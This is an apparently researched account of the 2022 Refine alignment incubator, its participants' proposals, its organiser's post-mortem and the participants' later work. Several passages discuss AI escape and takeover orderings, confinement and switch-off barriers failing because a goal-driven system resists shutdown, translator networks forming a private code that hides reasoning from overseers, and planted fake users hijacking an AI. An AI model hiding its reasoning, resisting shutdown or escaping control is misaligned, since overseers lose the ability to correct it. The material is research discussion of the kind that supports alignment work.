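Leake's proposal, the insulated goal-program, splits building a safe AI into two tasks. Researchers would build a very intelligent AI whose only goal is to run a certain program, and separately write that program so that it produces something valuable. The program might simulate researchers with unlimited time to solve alignment, or search for a good world. Because the AI gains nothing by altering the program, researchers would not have to defend the program against a superintelligent opponent.

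The AI would turn everything it could reach, including the Earth, into computing hardware for the program. Leake openly accepted this extreme consequence, hoping that people, or at least their values, would survive inside the program. She also hoped the program could take in the state of the world beforehand, so that it might simulate the Earth again.

A commenter pointed out that others had long discussed this approach under the name "indirect normativity", and that he had once preferred it himself. He now thought it failed for several reasons. The obvious program would contain a digital copy of a human mind, which nobody is likely to make before superintelligent AI. If researchers had a good enough imitation of a person, they could use it to guide an AI directly and leave the physical world intact. And nobody knew how to build an AI that wants to run a given program. A second commenter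 disputed the last point, because Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian physicalism", a mathematical theory of agents, already lets a designer define an AI's goal in terms of which programs should run. The exchange gave Leake specific objections and a theory to read, the kind of feedback Shimi thought newcomers rarely got.

For the third blog post day, Leake compared the orders in which an improving AI might gain certain abilities. Suppose its designers give it a mathematically defined goal. If it can work out what that goal implies before it can escape their control, they can check the implications and correct the goal. If it can escape first but cannot yet take over, they may still be able to intervene. If it can destroy the Earth before it understands the goal, even a perfect goal may not save anyone. Leake imagined such an AI concluding afterwards that it had made a mistake. She expected that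 an AI able to escape would soon be able to destroy the Earth. The post sorts scenarios but gives few reasons to think one order more likely than another.

Her example of a mathematically defined goal was PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that identifies the agents that brought it into existence, infers what they want and helps them get it. Gietelink Oldenziel had planned five posts on the same proposal, including one on its possible flaws. Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace* (2022), a sequence of seven posts, also drew on Kosoy's work for one of its assumptions. Three of the five participants turned to the work of Kosoy, an established researcher and one of Refine's outside reviewers, although none of them worked under her. This counts against the idea that a mentor without an agenda is enough to keep people's ideas from converging, though it may only mean that her work was good.

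Bricman published the first three proposals in his sequence within eight days in September. In the first, "oversight leagues", an AI system trains against an evaluator that also keeps improving, so that the system never learns to exploit a fixed one.

His next proposal, "ideological inference engines", replaced the evolving judge with an evolving text. People would write down some of their values, perhaps as a list of principles. A language model would suggest additions, and another model would keep the ones that the existing text supports. A third component would score the AI's behaviour by how well it fits the text. Developers already trained language models on human ratings of their answers, and Bricman suggested using this score instead.

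For example, people might start with the principle that nobody should deceive those who trust them, and the language model could add that doctors should not hide a diagnosis. If a patient has asked not to be told, the principle does not decide the case, and the model has to rely on what it learned from other texts. Bricman compared this to software that sharpens a blurred photograph, because many sharp pictures would blur into the same one. He hoped that a language model's general knowledge of people would make its guesses better than chance.

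He found other weaknesses himself. Only the text would grow, while the models that extend it and check behaviour against it would stay fixed, so a more capable AI might learn to exploit those models instead. Partway through, he also noticed that one of his remedies contradicted one of his assumptions, and he left the contradiction in the post. No reader commented on the proposal. Three months later Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that also uses a language model and a short list of written principles to replace part of the human feedback. Anthropic's list did not grow as Bricman's text would, so the method's results provide little evidence about the most original part of his idea. They do suggest he was working in a promising area, though a large company was also exploring it.

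Bricman's first two proposals both relied on a procedure for finding human values, so that nobody had to specify them in advance. By his third, he had recognised that the procedure itself could be wrong. That proposal, **representational tethers**, would instead push the AI to think in concepts that people can understand.

The proposal requires a narrow point in the neural network through which all its information passes. One translator model turns the network's activity at this point into a pattern of human brain activity or ordinary written language. A second translator turns that back into network activity, and the network continues from this reconstruction. Training penalises inaccuracy, measured by the distance between the original activity and the reconstruction, and unnaturalness, measured by how unlikely the translation would be among real examples of human brain activity or writing.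 Reducing one can increase the other. Two brain states used as 0 and 1 could encode everything exactly but would look nothing like human thought, and natural-looking thoughts might lose the information.

Suppose a network decides on loans and relies partly on the applicant's postcode. If its reasoning has to pass through an English sentence, the network can use the postcode only if the sentence conveys it, so a person reading the sentence should see the problem. But both translators learn together, so they could end up with a private code in which "steady income" stands for a favoured postcode. The sentence would then read naturally and the reconstruction would be accurate, but the reader would not learn that the network had used the postcode.

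Bricman saw this problem and proposed anchoring the translators with a small set of matched examples, as developers of machine translation do. He also doubted that a private code could stay natural in every context, since a translator that always swapped "red" for "blue" would sooner or later write about blue roses as a sign of love. He thought that finding a code that always read naturally would be almost the same as learning human concepts. The loan example suggests otherwise, because a code that covers only a few facts has few chances to sound odd. Bricman asked for counterexamples, but nobody commented on the post. He also worried that a second of the network's thinking might take an hour to read.

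Bricman compared his proposal at length with several similar existing projects. The Visible Thoughts Project, for instance, aimed to train language models on stories annotated with the characters' thoughts, whereas his method needed no such data. Other researchers later found support for the premise that human-like concepts are useful. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) reports that AI systems whose representations resemble people's can learn an individual's values more safely. Google DeepMind (2025) adjusted image-recognition models to organise pictures more as people do, tested them on picking the odd one out of three images, and found that they became more robust and generalised better. Neither project made a network translate its thinking into human terms and back, so neither provides evidence about the private code.

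Bricman's posts show the intended cycle of proposing, criticising and revising more clearly than the other participants' posts do. The inference engines merged two of his earlier proposals, and he worried that they had lost a useful feature of one of them. After the tethers, he moved on to the theory of "coupled optimizers", where one learning process acts on another, and then to a catalogue of the assumptions that learning systems start from. It is hard to tell from the posts whether he was getting closer to a research agenda or moving from one topic to the next.

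### Guides and the view from engineering

Chin returned to industrial safety in a post for the second blog post day and developed the topic in *Embedding safety in ML development* (2022), published on 31 October. The later post, written for people who build machine-learning systems, organises known ideas using safety engineers' "bow tie" diagram. The diagram has the event to avoid at its centre. One side shows the hazard, the threats that could lead to the event, and barriers that might stop those threats. The other side shows the consequences and the measures that could limit them.

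In *Embedding safety in ML development*, the hazard is misalignment, and the two threats are how hard a system optimises and how much influence it has. To limit optimisation, developers could build a system that picks at random from the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the best one. To limit influence, they could cut it off from the outside world or decide not to release it. If these barriers failed, they might still be able to switch it off. Chin explained how nearly every barrier could fail. For example, the people in charge might let a confined system out, and a system with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

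Engineers combine imperfect barriers because several together can be much safer than one. If three barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. The calculation doesn't hold when the hazard is a system looking for gaps, because one clever enough to get past the first barrier is more likely to get past the next. Chin conceded that none of the measures would work against a strong general AI, and proposed them for weaker systems that could still do serious damage. Chin also expected companies to treat safety requirements as boxes to tick, and wrote that none of the ideas were new. A reader suggested a stronger form of confinement, training an AI inside a simulation that it cannot discover is a simulation.

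Two weeks after starting Refine, Chin had written about the professional habit that once got in the way. Shimi had hoped to recruit people with this kind of outside perspective, although Chin's led to a clearer arrangement of existing ideas rather than a new approach.

Chin also wrote three guides for other newcomers. *Summary of ML Safety Course* (2022) condenses a course by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It covers topics such as teaching a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs and checking that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A companion post gave Chin's opinion of the course. Chin published the third guide, an introduction to the technical side of the field, on 4 November, warning that it might not represent the field accurately. The guides did little to further Refine's aim, but they were useful in a field that was hard to enter.

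### Readers and writing habits

The participants' posts fall roughly into new proposals, accounts of how the author understood the problem, and guides. LessWrong readers gave the most points to the accounts and guides.

| Subject of the post | Author | Kind | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of unwritten posts | Gietelink Oldenziel | Account | 54 | 8 |
| Missing the point of the alignment problem | Chin | Account | 53 | 7 |
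| Opinion of the ML Safety Course | Chin | Guide | 50 | 3 |
| Introduction to the field | Chin | Guide | 42 | 3 |
| How values could reach an AI's actions | Linsefors | Account | 31 | 11 |
| Representational tethers | Bricman | Proposal | 30 | 0 |
| Bow tie model for developers | Chin | Guide | 24 | 1 |
| Oversight leagues | Bricman | Proposal | 20 | 6 |
| Ideological inference engines | Bricman | Proposal | 6 | 0 |

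Points partly reflect how many people can follow a post, so a low score is weak evidence of a technical proposal's quality. The most popular post was an openly unfinished list, although Shimi had expected readers to prefer work that looks complete.

The comment counts matter more for a programme built on feedback. Eight of the 19 listed posts got no comments, and the four from the first blog post day got 26 of the 57 comments. Bricman got none on five of the seven posts in his sequence. Most of the criticism that shaped the later work probably came from inside the programme. Bricman thanked Shimi and three other participants for feedback on the tethers, and Linsefors had thanked Shimi and three participants for comments on her account. The participants were a steadier audience for each other than the public was, but they were few and had all taken the same course.

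Only Gietelink Oldenziel wrote at any length about what had helped him write, in a post of 25 October. He had switched from full posts to short notes, left drafts to sit instead of finishing them in one go, and lowered his expectations. He often started from something he had already posted on Twitter or complained about to a friend, and paid someone to do some of the routine tasks. Writing with other people helped, especially with Adam Shai, who was not in the cohort, but it failed when the writers' aims or tastes differed. Software transcripts of his spoken rants were too messy to use as drafts.

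Most of these are habits that a person could pick up without an incubator, but the exception was company. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that knowing people in Conjecture's London office who were excited to read his work made a big difference. At home he knew no one else interested in alignment.

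## The organiser's verdict and the objections to it

Shimi published his post-mortem a few weeks after the cohort finished. In the version on Conjecture's website, he states the programme's target, assesses the programme against it, and asks whether it was the right target. Nearly everything people have since said about Refine's results is based on this post. Critics who reviewed Conjecture in June 2023 also judged the incubator unsuccessful, but they relied only on Shimi's account.

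### The score

Refine aimed to produce conceptual researchers with "radically different agendas" of their own, instead of more people following established approaches. Shimi's examples of such researchers were Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes. This is a demanding standard for a three-month programme, since all five had worked on alignment for years. Shimi had enlisted four of them as Refine's outside reviewers.

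Shimi had pursued the target by looking for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking. This was a criterion for choosing participants, but not for judging whether the agendas they produced were radically different, so the verdict depended on Shimi's own sense of what counted as different.

He reported what the participants were doing after the programme without saying who was doing what.

| Situation after the programme | Participants |
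|---|---|
| Pursuing their own research bets, which were not radically different from established approaches | 2 |
| Still building a research bet | 1 |
| Had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means supporting or recruiting researchers | 1 |
| Felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment | 1 |

Nobody had a radically different agenda, so Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5.

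Refine aimed for both independence and originality, and the cohort did better on independence. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, and a third was trying to develop one. The participant who moved into field-building may have found something more useful to do. Under Shimi's measure, they all count the same as someone who learned nothing.

Shimi announced the target before the cohort met and kept to it even though the result was embarrassing. If he had chosen the measure afterwards, he could have picked the number of posts or the participants' satisfaction and reported a success.

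### What Shimi counted in the programme's favour

Shimi was still happy with much of what had happened. Several alignment researchers had told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. All five had become more productive, some at writing and others at revising their ideas, and they had met many established researchers and other newcomers. Shimi found some of their posts exciting. He had also quickly learned to manage people. He expected most of the five, if not all, to make relevant contributions to the field.

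In a leaving survey, all the participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This is the only direct evidence of the programme's effect compared with what would have happened without it.

The survey is weak evidence, because participants could not know how their autumn would have gone without Refine. All five had also chosen Refine over their alternatives, so they presumably expected it to be better, and they had just spent three months with people who supported them. The answers also do not directly show whether Refine met its target, since a participant can gain more from a programme than from any alternative and still leave without a research agenda.

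The researchers' praise is harder to assess. Shimi noted in a footnote that some participants had worked in alignment before they came, so Refine deserves only part of the credit for what they understood. He also said that some of the feedback was negative, but he gave the praise more weight because he thought alignment researchers were so negative in general.

That reasoning is sound up to a point. In an invented example, a researcher praises 30 per cent of newcomers who understand the problem deeply and 5 per cent of those who don't. Praise makes the odds that a newcomer understands the problem deeply six times higher, while an unfavourable opinion cuts them by about a quarter. One favourable opinion therefore outweighs three unfavourable ones, but six unfavourable ones would cancel it. Shimi did not report how many of each he had received. People may also be kinder to an organiser than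 in a review for strangers.

The planned outside review could have settled some of this, but none of the five reviewers appears to have published a judgment. The page collecting posts about Refine on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum consists mostly of the participants' work and Shimi's reports. His post-mortem mentions feedback from "multiple alignment researchers" but does not name or quote them, so readers can't tell whether they were the promised reviewers.

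This matters for the score as well as the benefits. A reviewer might have judged one of the two research bets more original than Shimi did, or dismissed both.

### Recruitment, selection and teaching

Shimi blamed the result on a "lack of optimization", meaning that he had not pushed hard enough towards radically different agendas when he recruited, selected and taught.

He had advertised on the websites, Slack groups and Discord servers of two overlapping communities, effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and the rationalist community around LessWrong. The applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was no way he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist without targeted outreach. He thought every training programme he knew of had this problem. Even PIBBSS, which had a more diverse cohort, had struggled with the fields furthest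 from alignment, such as the social sciences.

Even Chin, the engineer from the oil and gas industry, had already taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Shimi now accepted that his applicants were alike before he met them, an explanation closer to Wentworth's than to his own from July.

On selection, Shimi listed four traits that an organiser has to "push really hard for" to get people who will work independently straight after the programme:

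- They want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible.
- They can tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research.
- They can generate their own ideas.
- They can make mistakes and update.

His original criteria had stressed resourcefulness and unusual ideas, which overlap with the last two traits. The first two are more about what a person wants and what kind of life they can tolerate. Most of the cohort scored well overall, but everyone needed to improve on at least one trait.

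This diagnosis is plausible, especially for the participants who turned to field-building or wanted more training first, since neither was about to start independent research. But Shimi wrote the list after he knew the results. He also found a weakness in all five participants, so the list does not explain why only two of them had research bets. Many successful researchers would probably fall short on one of the four traits too.

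The first two remedies also conflict. If half of all applicants had each trait and the traits were unrelated, only one applicant in sixteen would have all four, and an organiser would need about 80 applicants to fill a cohort of five. Linguists and sociologists who have never thought about alignment are less likely to want to work on it immediately, so reaching out to them would make the search longer. An organiser could give them time to become interested, but that is difficult within three months.

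Shimi's third criticism was of the teaching. The cohort had mostly discussed epistemological vigilance and Unbounded Atomic Optimization, his own abstraction of the alignment problem, and received feedback on ideas. He now wanted participants to start by building a "gears-level model" of alignment, an understanding detailed enough to explain how each part of the problem affects the others. They would do more explicit exercises, spend the early weeks finding as many holes as possible in models of alignment, and survey current research broadly. One exercise he named was a "treeory of change", apparently a theory of change (an account of how a piece of work leads to its goal) laid out as a tree.

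He thought all five had reached a deep understanding by the end, but more slowly than necessary. Until they did, he had to spend much of his time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment. In the earlier trustee example, someone who had already practised looking for flaws would have noticed without help that nobody may be able to dismiss a powerful AI. The mentor could then have started with the more promising question of which temptations to remove beforehand.

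A tour of current research in the first weeks would bring back the risk that led Shimi to keep the teaching short, because it would give everyone the same view of the field. Looking for flaws in existing models might protect participants from this better, because it teaches them to doubt what they are learning, but nobody has tested whether it does.

Shimi did not list the programme's length among its failures. He still described the new teaching methods as first steps towards producing worthwhile conceptual research "quickly". His critics in 2024 thought the length was the most obvious problem.

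### Doubts about the target

Shimi stressed that all of this assumed the target was right, which he had come to doubt. He argued that creating new researchers avoids the central difficulty of finding out concretely what needs doing to solve alignment and what kind of person is best suited to do it. An organiser who trains researchers without answering these questions leaves them to the next generation.

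He accepted that this can be the right choice when there is plenty of time, since trained researchers go on to produce results and train others. The amount of time matters a lot. In April 2022, Shimi had thought the field might have 5 to 15 years. Wentworth guessed that a typical newcomer needs about 5 years to reach plausibly useful work, so someone who started in 2022 would contribute nothing if the field had 5 years, and 10 years of work if it had 15. Wentworth also guessed that his own training had saved the median participant 3 years, and a saving of that size would raise those figures to 3 and 13 years.

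Shimi added that even with little time left, passing the problem on might be best for someone with no ideas of their own. But he had a plan, and his epistemology team at Conjecture was already studying why alignment is hard and how to deal with the difficulties. He thought nobody else was taking that approach. He also considered himself worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew. His unusual ideas were all he could offer that they couldn't, and he could share those without running a programme.

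This is a good argument for Shimi to stop running Refine, but a weaker one against the target. It depends on his having a promising plan, which most people who might run such a programme lack. It also fits poorly with his original argument for variety, which implied that his own plan was one more partial approach and that the field still needed people with different ones. He could answer that a neglected approach adds to the field's variety whether a newcomer or an experienced researcher pursues it, and that he would get to work on his sooner.

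The timing of Shimi's doubt about the target is also somewhat suspect, because anyone who has just missed a target has a motive to decide that it didn't matter. He reduced this problem by reporting the result first and discussing the target separately, so readers who reject his second thoughts still have the result.

### Why there was no second cohort

Shimi gave three reasons for stopping. Aiming properly at the target would take more effort than he had put in. He thought SERI MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual alignment research, and its organisers seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He also considered his epistemology team's work more fundamental and more neglected than field-building, "at least in the current climate".

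Of the organiser's three reasons for stopping, only the need for more effort has much to do with how the cohort turned out. He could have given the other two even if one or two participants had left with original agendas, so his decision to stop is weak evidence of whether the method could work. He did not mention money, although the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of Conjecture's investors, collapsed that month.

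Readers questioned the reliance on SERI MATS. One who admired the programme, commenting on Conjecture's post-mortem, pointed out that some of its mentors might encourage new agendas but the programme as a whole did not emphasise them. It had also recruited almost entirely from the effective altruism, rationalist and AI safety communities, and seemed to favour applicants with existing work or connections in the field. The reader agreed that this made sense for most purposes, since past work and endorsements are useful signals, but not for a programme looking for odd and uncorrelated ideas. Refine had recruited from much the same places, but the reader expected a second version to recruit more widely.

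The reader asked which of Refine's lessons SERI MATS might adopt, and whether someone should now fill the gap. Shimi had shared some of his thinking with the SERI MATS organisers, including the idea of productive mistakes and a short reading list showing how untidy scientific progress has usually been, and he understood that they would include it in a future programme. He also had the impression that they were trying to give participants a broader view of the field than one mentor's. He thought SERI MATS would cover most of Refine's value except its outreach to people with very different backgrounds, and that PIBBSS had a reasonable chance of reaching them.

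Shimi also said that Refine had become less necessary since he thought of it. He had been motivated partly by frustration that people outside America had no programme to join in person, and that no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. He believed that SERI MATS, PIBBSS and newer programmes such as ARENA were fixing both problems. ARENA mainly teaches machine-learning engineering, so it can have helped only with the lack of in-person programmes.

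Another reader asked whether anyone had statistics on how many conceptual researchers SERI MATS or similar programmes had produced. Shimi knew of none, but guessed that the SERI MATS organisers might have some. His confidence that SERI MATS could take over from Refine was therefore an impression, and he could not compare Refine's success rate of zero with that of any other programme.

By 2024, it was clearer that the gap remained. In a LessWrong discussion that May about which researchers the field needed, Kidd, the co-lead of MATS, wrote that his programme wanted to keep supporting novel ideas as far as its constraints allowed, "but we aren't Refine". He thought newcomers inclined towards theory had few mentors, jobs or grants to help them mature. The discussion became the most detailed public argument about Refine's result.

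### Whether the measure was too harsh

Kidd also gives out donors' money as a "regrantor" on the funding site Manifund, and in that role he offered to consider funding a restart of Refine or something like it. Benson-Tilsen, an alignment theorist who posts as TsviBT, liked the idea but thought people need about ten times Refine's length, or two and a half years, to get going on a new conceptual direction. He had been arguing that funders should give a talented newcomer about three years to think about alignment from scratch, with a review after the first year.

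A third participant, Joe Collman, had discussed the result with Shimi more than a year earlier. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, he recalled that Shimi had little to add to his post-mortem. Collman saw Refine as more of a success than Shimi did. He thought it "a bit harsh" to count only genuinely new directions, because very few participants would find one even in a programme that did everything right. He expected the most common kind of success to be a variation on an existing approach. He agreed that the programme had clearly been too short.

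Benson-Tilsen agreed with Collman about the measure and suggested an easier, or at least different, one. He would ask established alignment thinkers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions, as shown by their resourcefulness, their ability to generate ideas and discard bad ones, and their willingness to face the hard parts of the problem.

| Measure | What counts as success | Result for Refine |
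|---|---|---|
| Shimi's | A radically different agenda by the end | 0 of 5 |
| Collman's, taken literally | A new direction, or a variation on an existing approach | 2 of 5, or 3 if the unfinished research bet worked out |
| Benson-Tilsen's | Established thinkers see a participant as well on the way to a new direction | Unknown without the outside reviewers' judgments |

Collman's measure is the fairer one for deciding whether Refine was worth running. Two people had research bets of their own after three months, which is a respectable result, although some participants already worked in alignment and might have developed such bets anyway. But his measure does not test what was distinctive about Refine. Apprenticeship programmes also produce people who work on variations of existing approaches, and Shimi designed Refine to produce something else. If variations count as success, there is much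 less reason to have a separate programme.

Benson-Tilsen's measure still emphasises new directions and allows for the time they take. Like Shimi's planned review, it is weak because established researchers might not recognise a promising idea unlike their own.

Collman thought a programme lasting years instead of months would demand a lot from whoever ran it. A participant loses little by spending three months in a poor programme, but two years could keep them from research they would have done elsewhere. He would be comfortable running a longer programme only if it was flexible enough not to hold people back. Benson-Tilsen thought organisers could handle this problem well enough to make a trial worth running for what people would learn from it.

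Kidd was unsure that unconditional grants of one to three years were the right approach if the recipients lacked mentors and ways to get useful feedback. He suggested exploratory doctorates, which offer several years of funding and a supervisor. Collman replied that a doctorate brings pressure to publish, which is one of the influences such newcomers need to avoid. From a list of academics interested in AI's existential risks, he would happily recommend three or four as supervisors for finding new approaches to the core problems, provided they agreed to the exploratory aim at the outset. Benson-Tilsen, who knew about a dozen people on the list, guessed that one or two would give a student that freedom.

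A year-long version of Refine for five people would cost about $180,000 in stipends at the 2022 rate, compared with $45,000 for three months. Kidd was willing to consider funding a restart. Benson-Tilsen offered to help with its design and grant applications, and perhaps to mentor, if someone else led it, but nobody in the exchange volunteered to do so.

### How much a cohort of five can show

The result of 0 out of 5 also comes from a very small sample, whichever measure is right. If each participant independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵.

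| True success rate | Chance of no successes among five |
|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 45% | 5% |

With five participants, a programme that turns one in ten into an original researcher would still produce none more than half the time. Statisticians often summarise a result like this with a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, the success rate at which five failures in a row would happen only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 45 per cent. Refine's result is therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate of one half, but consistent with a rate of a tenth or a fifth.

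The result does shift the balance between different views of the programme. Suppose an observer initially thought true success rates of zero, 10 per cent and 40 per cent were equally likely. After five failures, the observer should put their probabilities at about 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The optimistic view is now unlikely, but the observer still can't say with any confidence whether the method works occasionally or never. Telling those two possibilities apart takes many more people. It would take 29 participants without a success, or about six cohorts of Refine's size, to lower the upper bound to 10 per cent.

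These figures assume that the participants' chances were independent, which is doubtful. All five came through the same advertisements, took the same course and had the same mentor, and the mistakes in recruitment and teaching that Shimi identified would have lowered everyone's chances at once. If a cohort always succeeded or failed together, five participants would provide no more information than one, and the upper bound would be 95 per cent. Refine lies somewhere between that extreme and full independence, so the five failures are weaker evidence than the table suggests.

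A low success rate could still have justified the programme. At 10 per cent, Refine would have produced one researcher with a radically different agenda for every two cohorts, at a cost of about $90,000 in stipends plus housing, travel and the mentor's time. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund had paid $60,000 for one year of Shimi's own independent research. If a new agenda is worth as much as Shimi believed when he started, a funder might accept a programme in which nine out of ten participants don't produce one, provided that they also gain something from it. The only cohort disappointed Shimi, but it was far too small to show whether Refine could succeed at that rate.

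## What the participants and the organiser did afterwards

Shimi scored the cohort a few weeks after the programme ended, when any new agenda would have been at most a few months old. The participants' later careers are another way to judge the cohort. Two of the five soon helped start research organisations. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal to develop her own alignment plan, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped launch Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training.

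### Leake and Orthogonal

Leake announced Orthogonal in spring 2023 as a European non-profit for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. She said several researchers already intended to join full time. She had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and was looking for funding, and she hoped to run a fellowship for newcomers if she found enough. She expected significant progress within months or years.

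Writing as carado (2023), she divided the work into two separate parts in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. The first was to write a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it. The second was to design an AI that takes such a goal and pursues it. Her candidate for the goal was QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval.

Leake first described QACI in October 2022, towards the end of Refine. It grew out of her first Refine post, which proposed an AI whose only goal is to run a certain program. That proposal left a large problem unsolved, because someone still had to write a program that would produce something valuable. QACI was a way to get the goal from a person without anyone having to write it down beforehand.

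### How QACI defines a goal

Nobody knows how to write human values as a formula. QACI avoids the problem by defining the goal as whatever a particular person would eventually write down if they had enough time to think. The formula then only has to identify the person and describe the thinking time. It works like this:

1. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large file of random data, a gigabyte in one version, and shows it to a user. Leake calls this file the question.
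2. The user spends a fixed period at the computer, such as a day, and saves a reply, which she calls the answer.
3. The designers give the AI a goal that depends on a counterfactual. What would the user have answered if the question file had contained some other text, such as a request for the right goal for an AI?
4. One day is too short to answer that, so the imagined user may reply with a request for another imagined day, in which the question file contains their notes so far.
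5. The chain of days ends when the user writes a finished formula, and the AI tries to do what scores well by that formula.

The file's gigabyte of random data almost certainly occurs nowhere else by chance, so a formula that mentions it can pick out one computer, one day and one person. What the user wrote on the real day hardly matters, since it also serves only to identify them. The interval lies in the AI's past, so the AI can't pressure or deceive the user to get an easier goal, as it could with someone who was still giving it instructions.

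QACI's mathematics describes how to find a person and ask them a question, and leaves the moral judgement to that person. Some readers of Orthogonal's plans objected that their own moral judgement could not be compressed into simple mathematics, but QACI does not require that.

Nobody could run the chain of imagined days exactly, because the definition refers to the whole history of the universe up to that day. Leake expected the AI to guess instead. In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, the characters discuss whether someone in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. People can answer that without simulating the universe, and Leake thought a more capable AI would make much better guesses of the same kind.

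### The mathematics of pointing at a person

Leake wrote a fuller version with Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, and most of its mathematics deals with finding the file. The formula considers every universe that a computer program could generate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Within each universe it looks for two functions. One separates a state of the world into the file's contents and everything else, and the other combines a different file with everything else. Leake and Persson favour functions that are simple and fast to run, so that the formula finds the file where it is actually stored and doesn't use an elaborate code to read it into unrelated matter.

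With the new file in place, the formula runs that universe's physics forward and searches for the user's answer in the same way. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives a score to each action the AI could take. In simplified form, the total score of an action *a* is

S(a) = Σ w(h) · s(h, a)

Here *h* is one hypothesis about which universe is real and where in it the file is, *w(h)* is the weight of that hypothesis, and *s(h, a)* is the score of action *a* under the answer found there. The AI should choose the action with the highest total.

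For example, suppose the real user has a weight of 0.7, and a fake user, planted by someone who wants to control the AI, has a weight of 0.3. Action A scores 0.9 with the real user and 0 with the fake one. Action B scores 0.2 with the real user and 1 with the fake one. A's weighted total is 0.63 and B's is 0.44, so the AI does what the real user prefers. If the real user's weight drops below about 0.59, the AI chooses B, and the person who planted the fake user gains control of it.

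An early version of Leake's proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warns that a hostile intelligence could fill much of the future with fake users that are easy to find. To count only users who came before the AI, Leake and Persson included a large collection of data that the designers would gather after the question but before launch, and required the question to come earlier than that data. They also wanted each imagined answer to carry a signature that the AI lacked the computing power to produce. For example, the signature might need a quantum computer while the AI had only an ordinary one.

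Leake also simplified what the AI does with the score. It would return a single action, such as a computer command, and then halt. She expected a capable system to use that action to build and launch a better AI. The designers would have to isolate the first system so that it could affect the world only through its output. Scoring actions instead of whole futures also lets a weaker system do something useful, such as returning advice that people can read.

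### Objections to QACI

The main objection is that the plan doesn't explain how to build an AI that takes a mathematical goal and pursues it. One reader said that nobody has any idea how to do this, and doubted that deciding what to do with such an AI was the difficult part. Leake replied that she did find it difficult, since a person who had such an AI would still need a goal to give it. Both parts are necessary, but the objection is strong because the goal is of little use until someone can build the AI. Even the formal version of the plan simply assumes a program that tries to find a high-scoring action.

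Outsiders also have little way of knowing whether Orthogonal made progress on the missing half. Leake believed that publishing a method for building such an AI would soon get everyone killed, so she planned to be careful about what she shared. Her position is consistent, but it leaves readers with only the goal to evaluate.

Another reader thought the AI would act too soon. In Leake's story, the system takes over computers, and perhaps turns uninhabited parts of the world into more computers, to work out what its goal is. The reader asked why it would be careful in the meantime. Leake answered that, even before it knew the details, it would guess that the user would strongly dislike damage. A different reader, mostly convinced after long discussions with her, worried that such a system might be too cautious to ever act. The plan works only if the AI's early guesses about one person are good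 enough to avoid both damage and inaction, and nobody can test those guesses yet because no such system exists.

Readers also questioned how original the idea was. One called it a minor variation on HCH, Paul Christiano's idealised process in which a person answers a question by handing parts of it to imagined copies of themselves, who can do the same, but noted that QACI needs only one real example of a question and an answer. Leake replied that the example serves less as training data than as a way to locate the user. Another commenter added that the AI cannot game something that has already happened. Leake's first description of QACI named Kosoy's PreDCA as an inspiration, which also has the AI work out its goal from someone who existed before it did.

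Leake wrote in 2023 that Orthogonal's plan might not save even a tenth of possible worlds, but she thought it was still the best available. She also thought language models were a distraction from the AI that would determine the future, a view more common then than it is now. QACI remains a design on paper, and several components of its formal statement are still lists of requirements. Leake describes herself on her Alignment Forum profile as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal.

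### Gietelink Oldenziel and Timaeus

Gietelink Oldenziel turned to a different kind of mathematics. The posts on Gietelink Oldenziel's profile include the 2023 proposal for "developmental interpretability", the announcement of Timaeus later that year, and Timaeus's reports on its first four months and on 2024.

Timaeus began with singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different result, and it penalises a model for the number of parameters it has. Neural networks break this assumption, because very many settings produce the same behaviour. Watanabe replaced the count of parameters with a "learning coefficient", which measures how complex a solution effectively is. Among possible solutions, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest value of roughly

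F = nL + λ ln n

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error and λ is its learning coefficient. Take a simple solution with an error of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, and a complex one with an error of 0.09 and a coefficient of 10. The simple solution wins until there are about 7,100 examples, and then the complex one takes over. Physicists would call such an abrupt switch a phase transition.

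Developmental interpretability is the attempt to find these switches while a network is training. Timaeus hoped it would lead to tests to catch dangerous abilities or values as they formed. Timaeus considered the strongest criticism to be that, although phase transitions do occur in neural networks, nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment. The formula also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while developers train real networks by a different procedure.

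Timaeus started with $142,000 from donors on Manifund, including Evan Hubinger, one of Refine's outside reviewers, and Ryan Kidd of MATS. It grew into one of the better-known groups working on the theory of alignment. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute formed a non-profit called Sequent in June 2026. Its founders included Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory for alignment, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, led Sequent.

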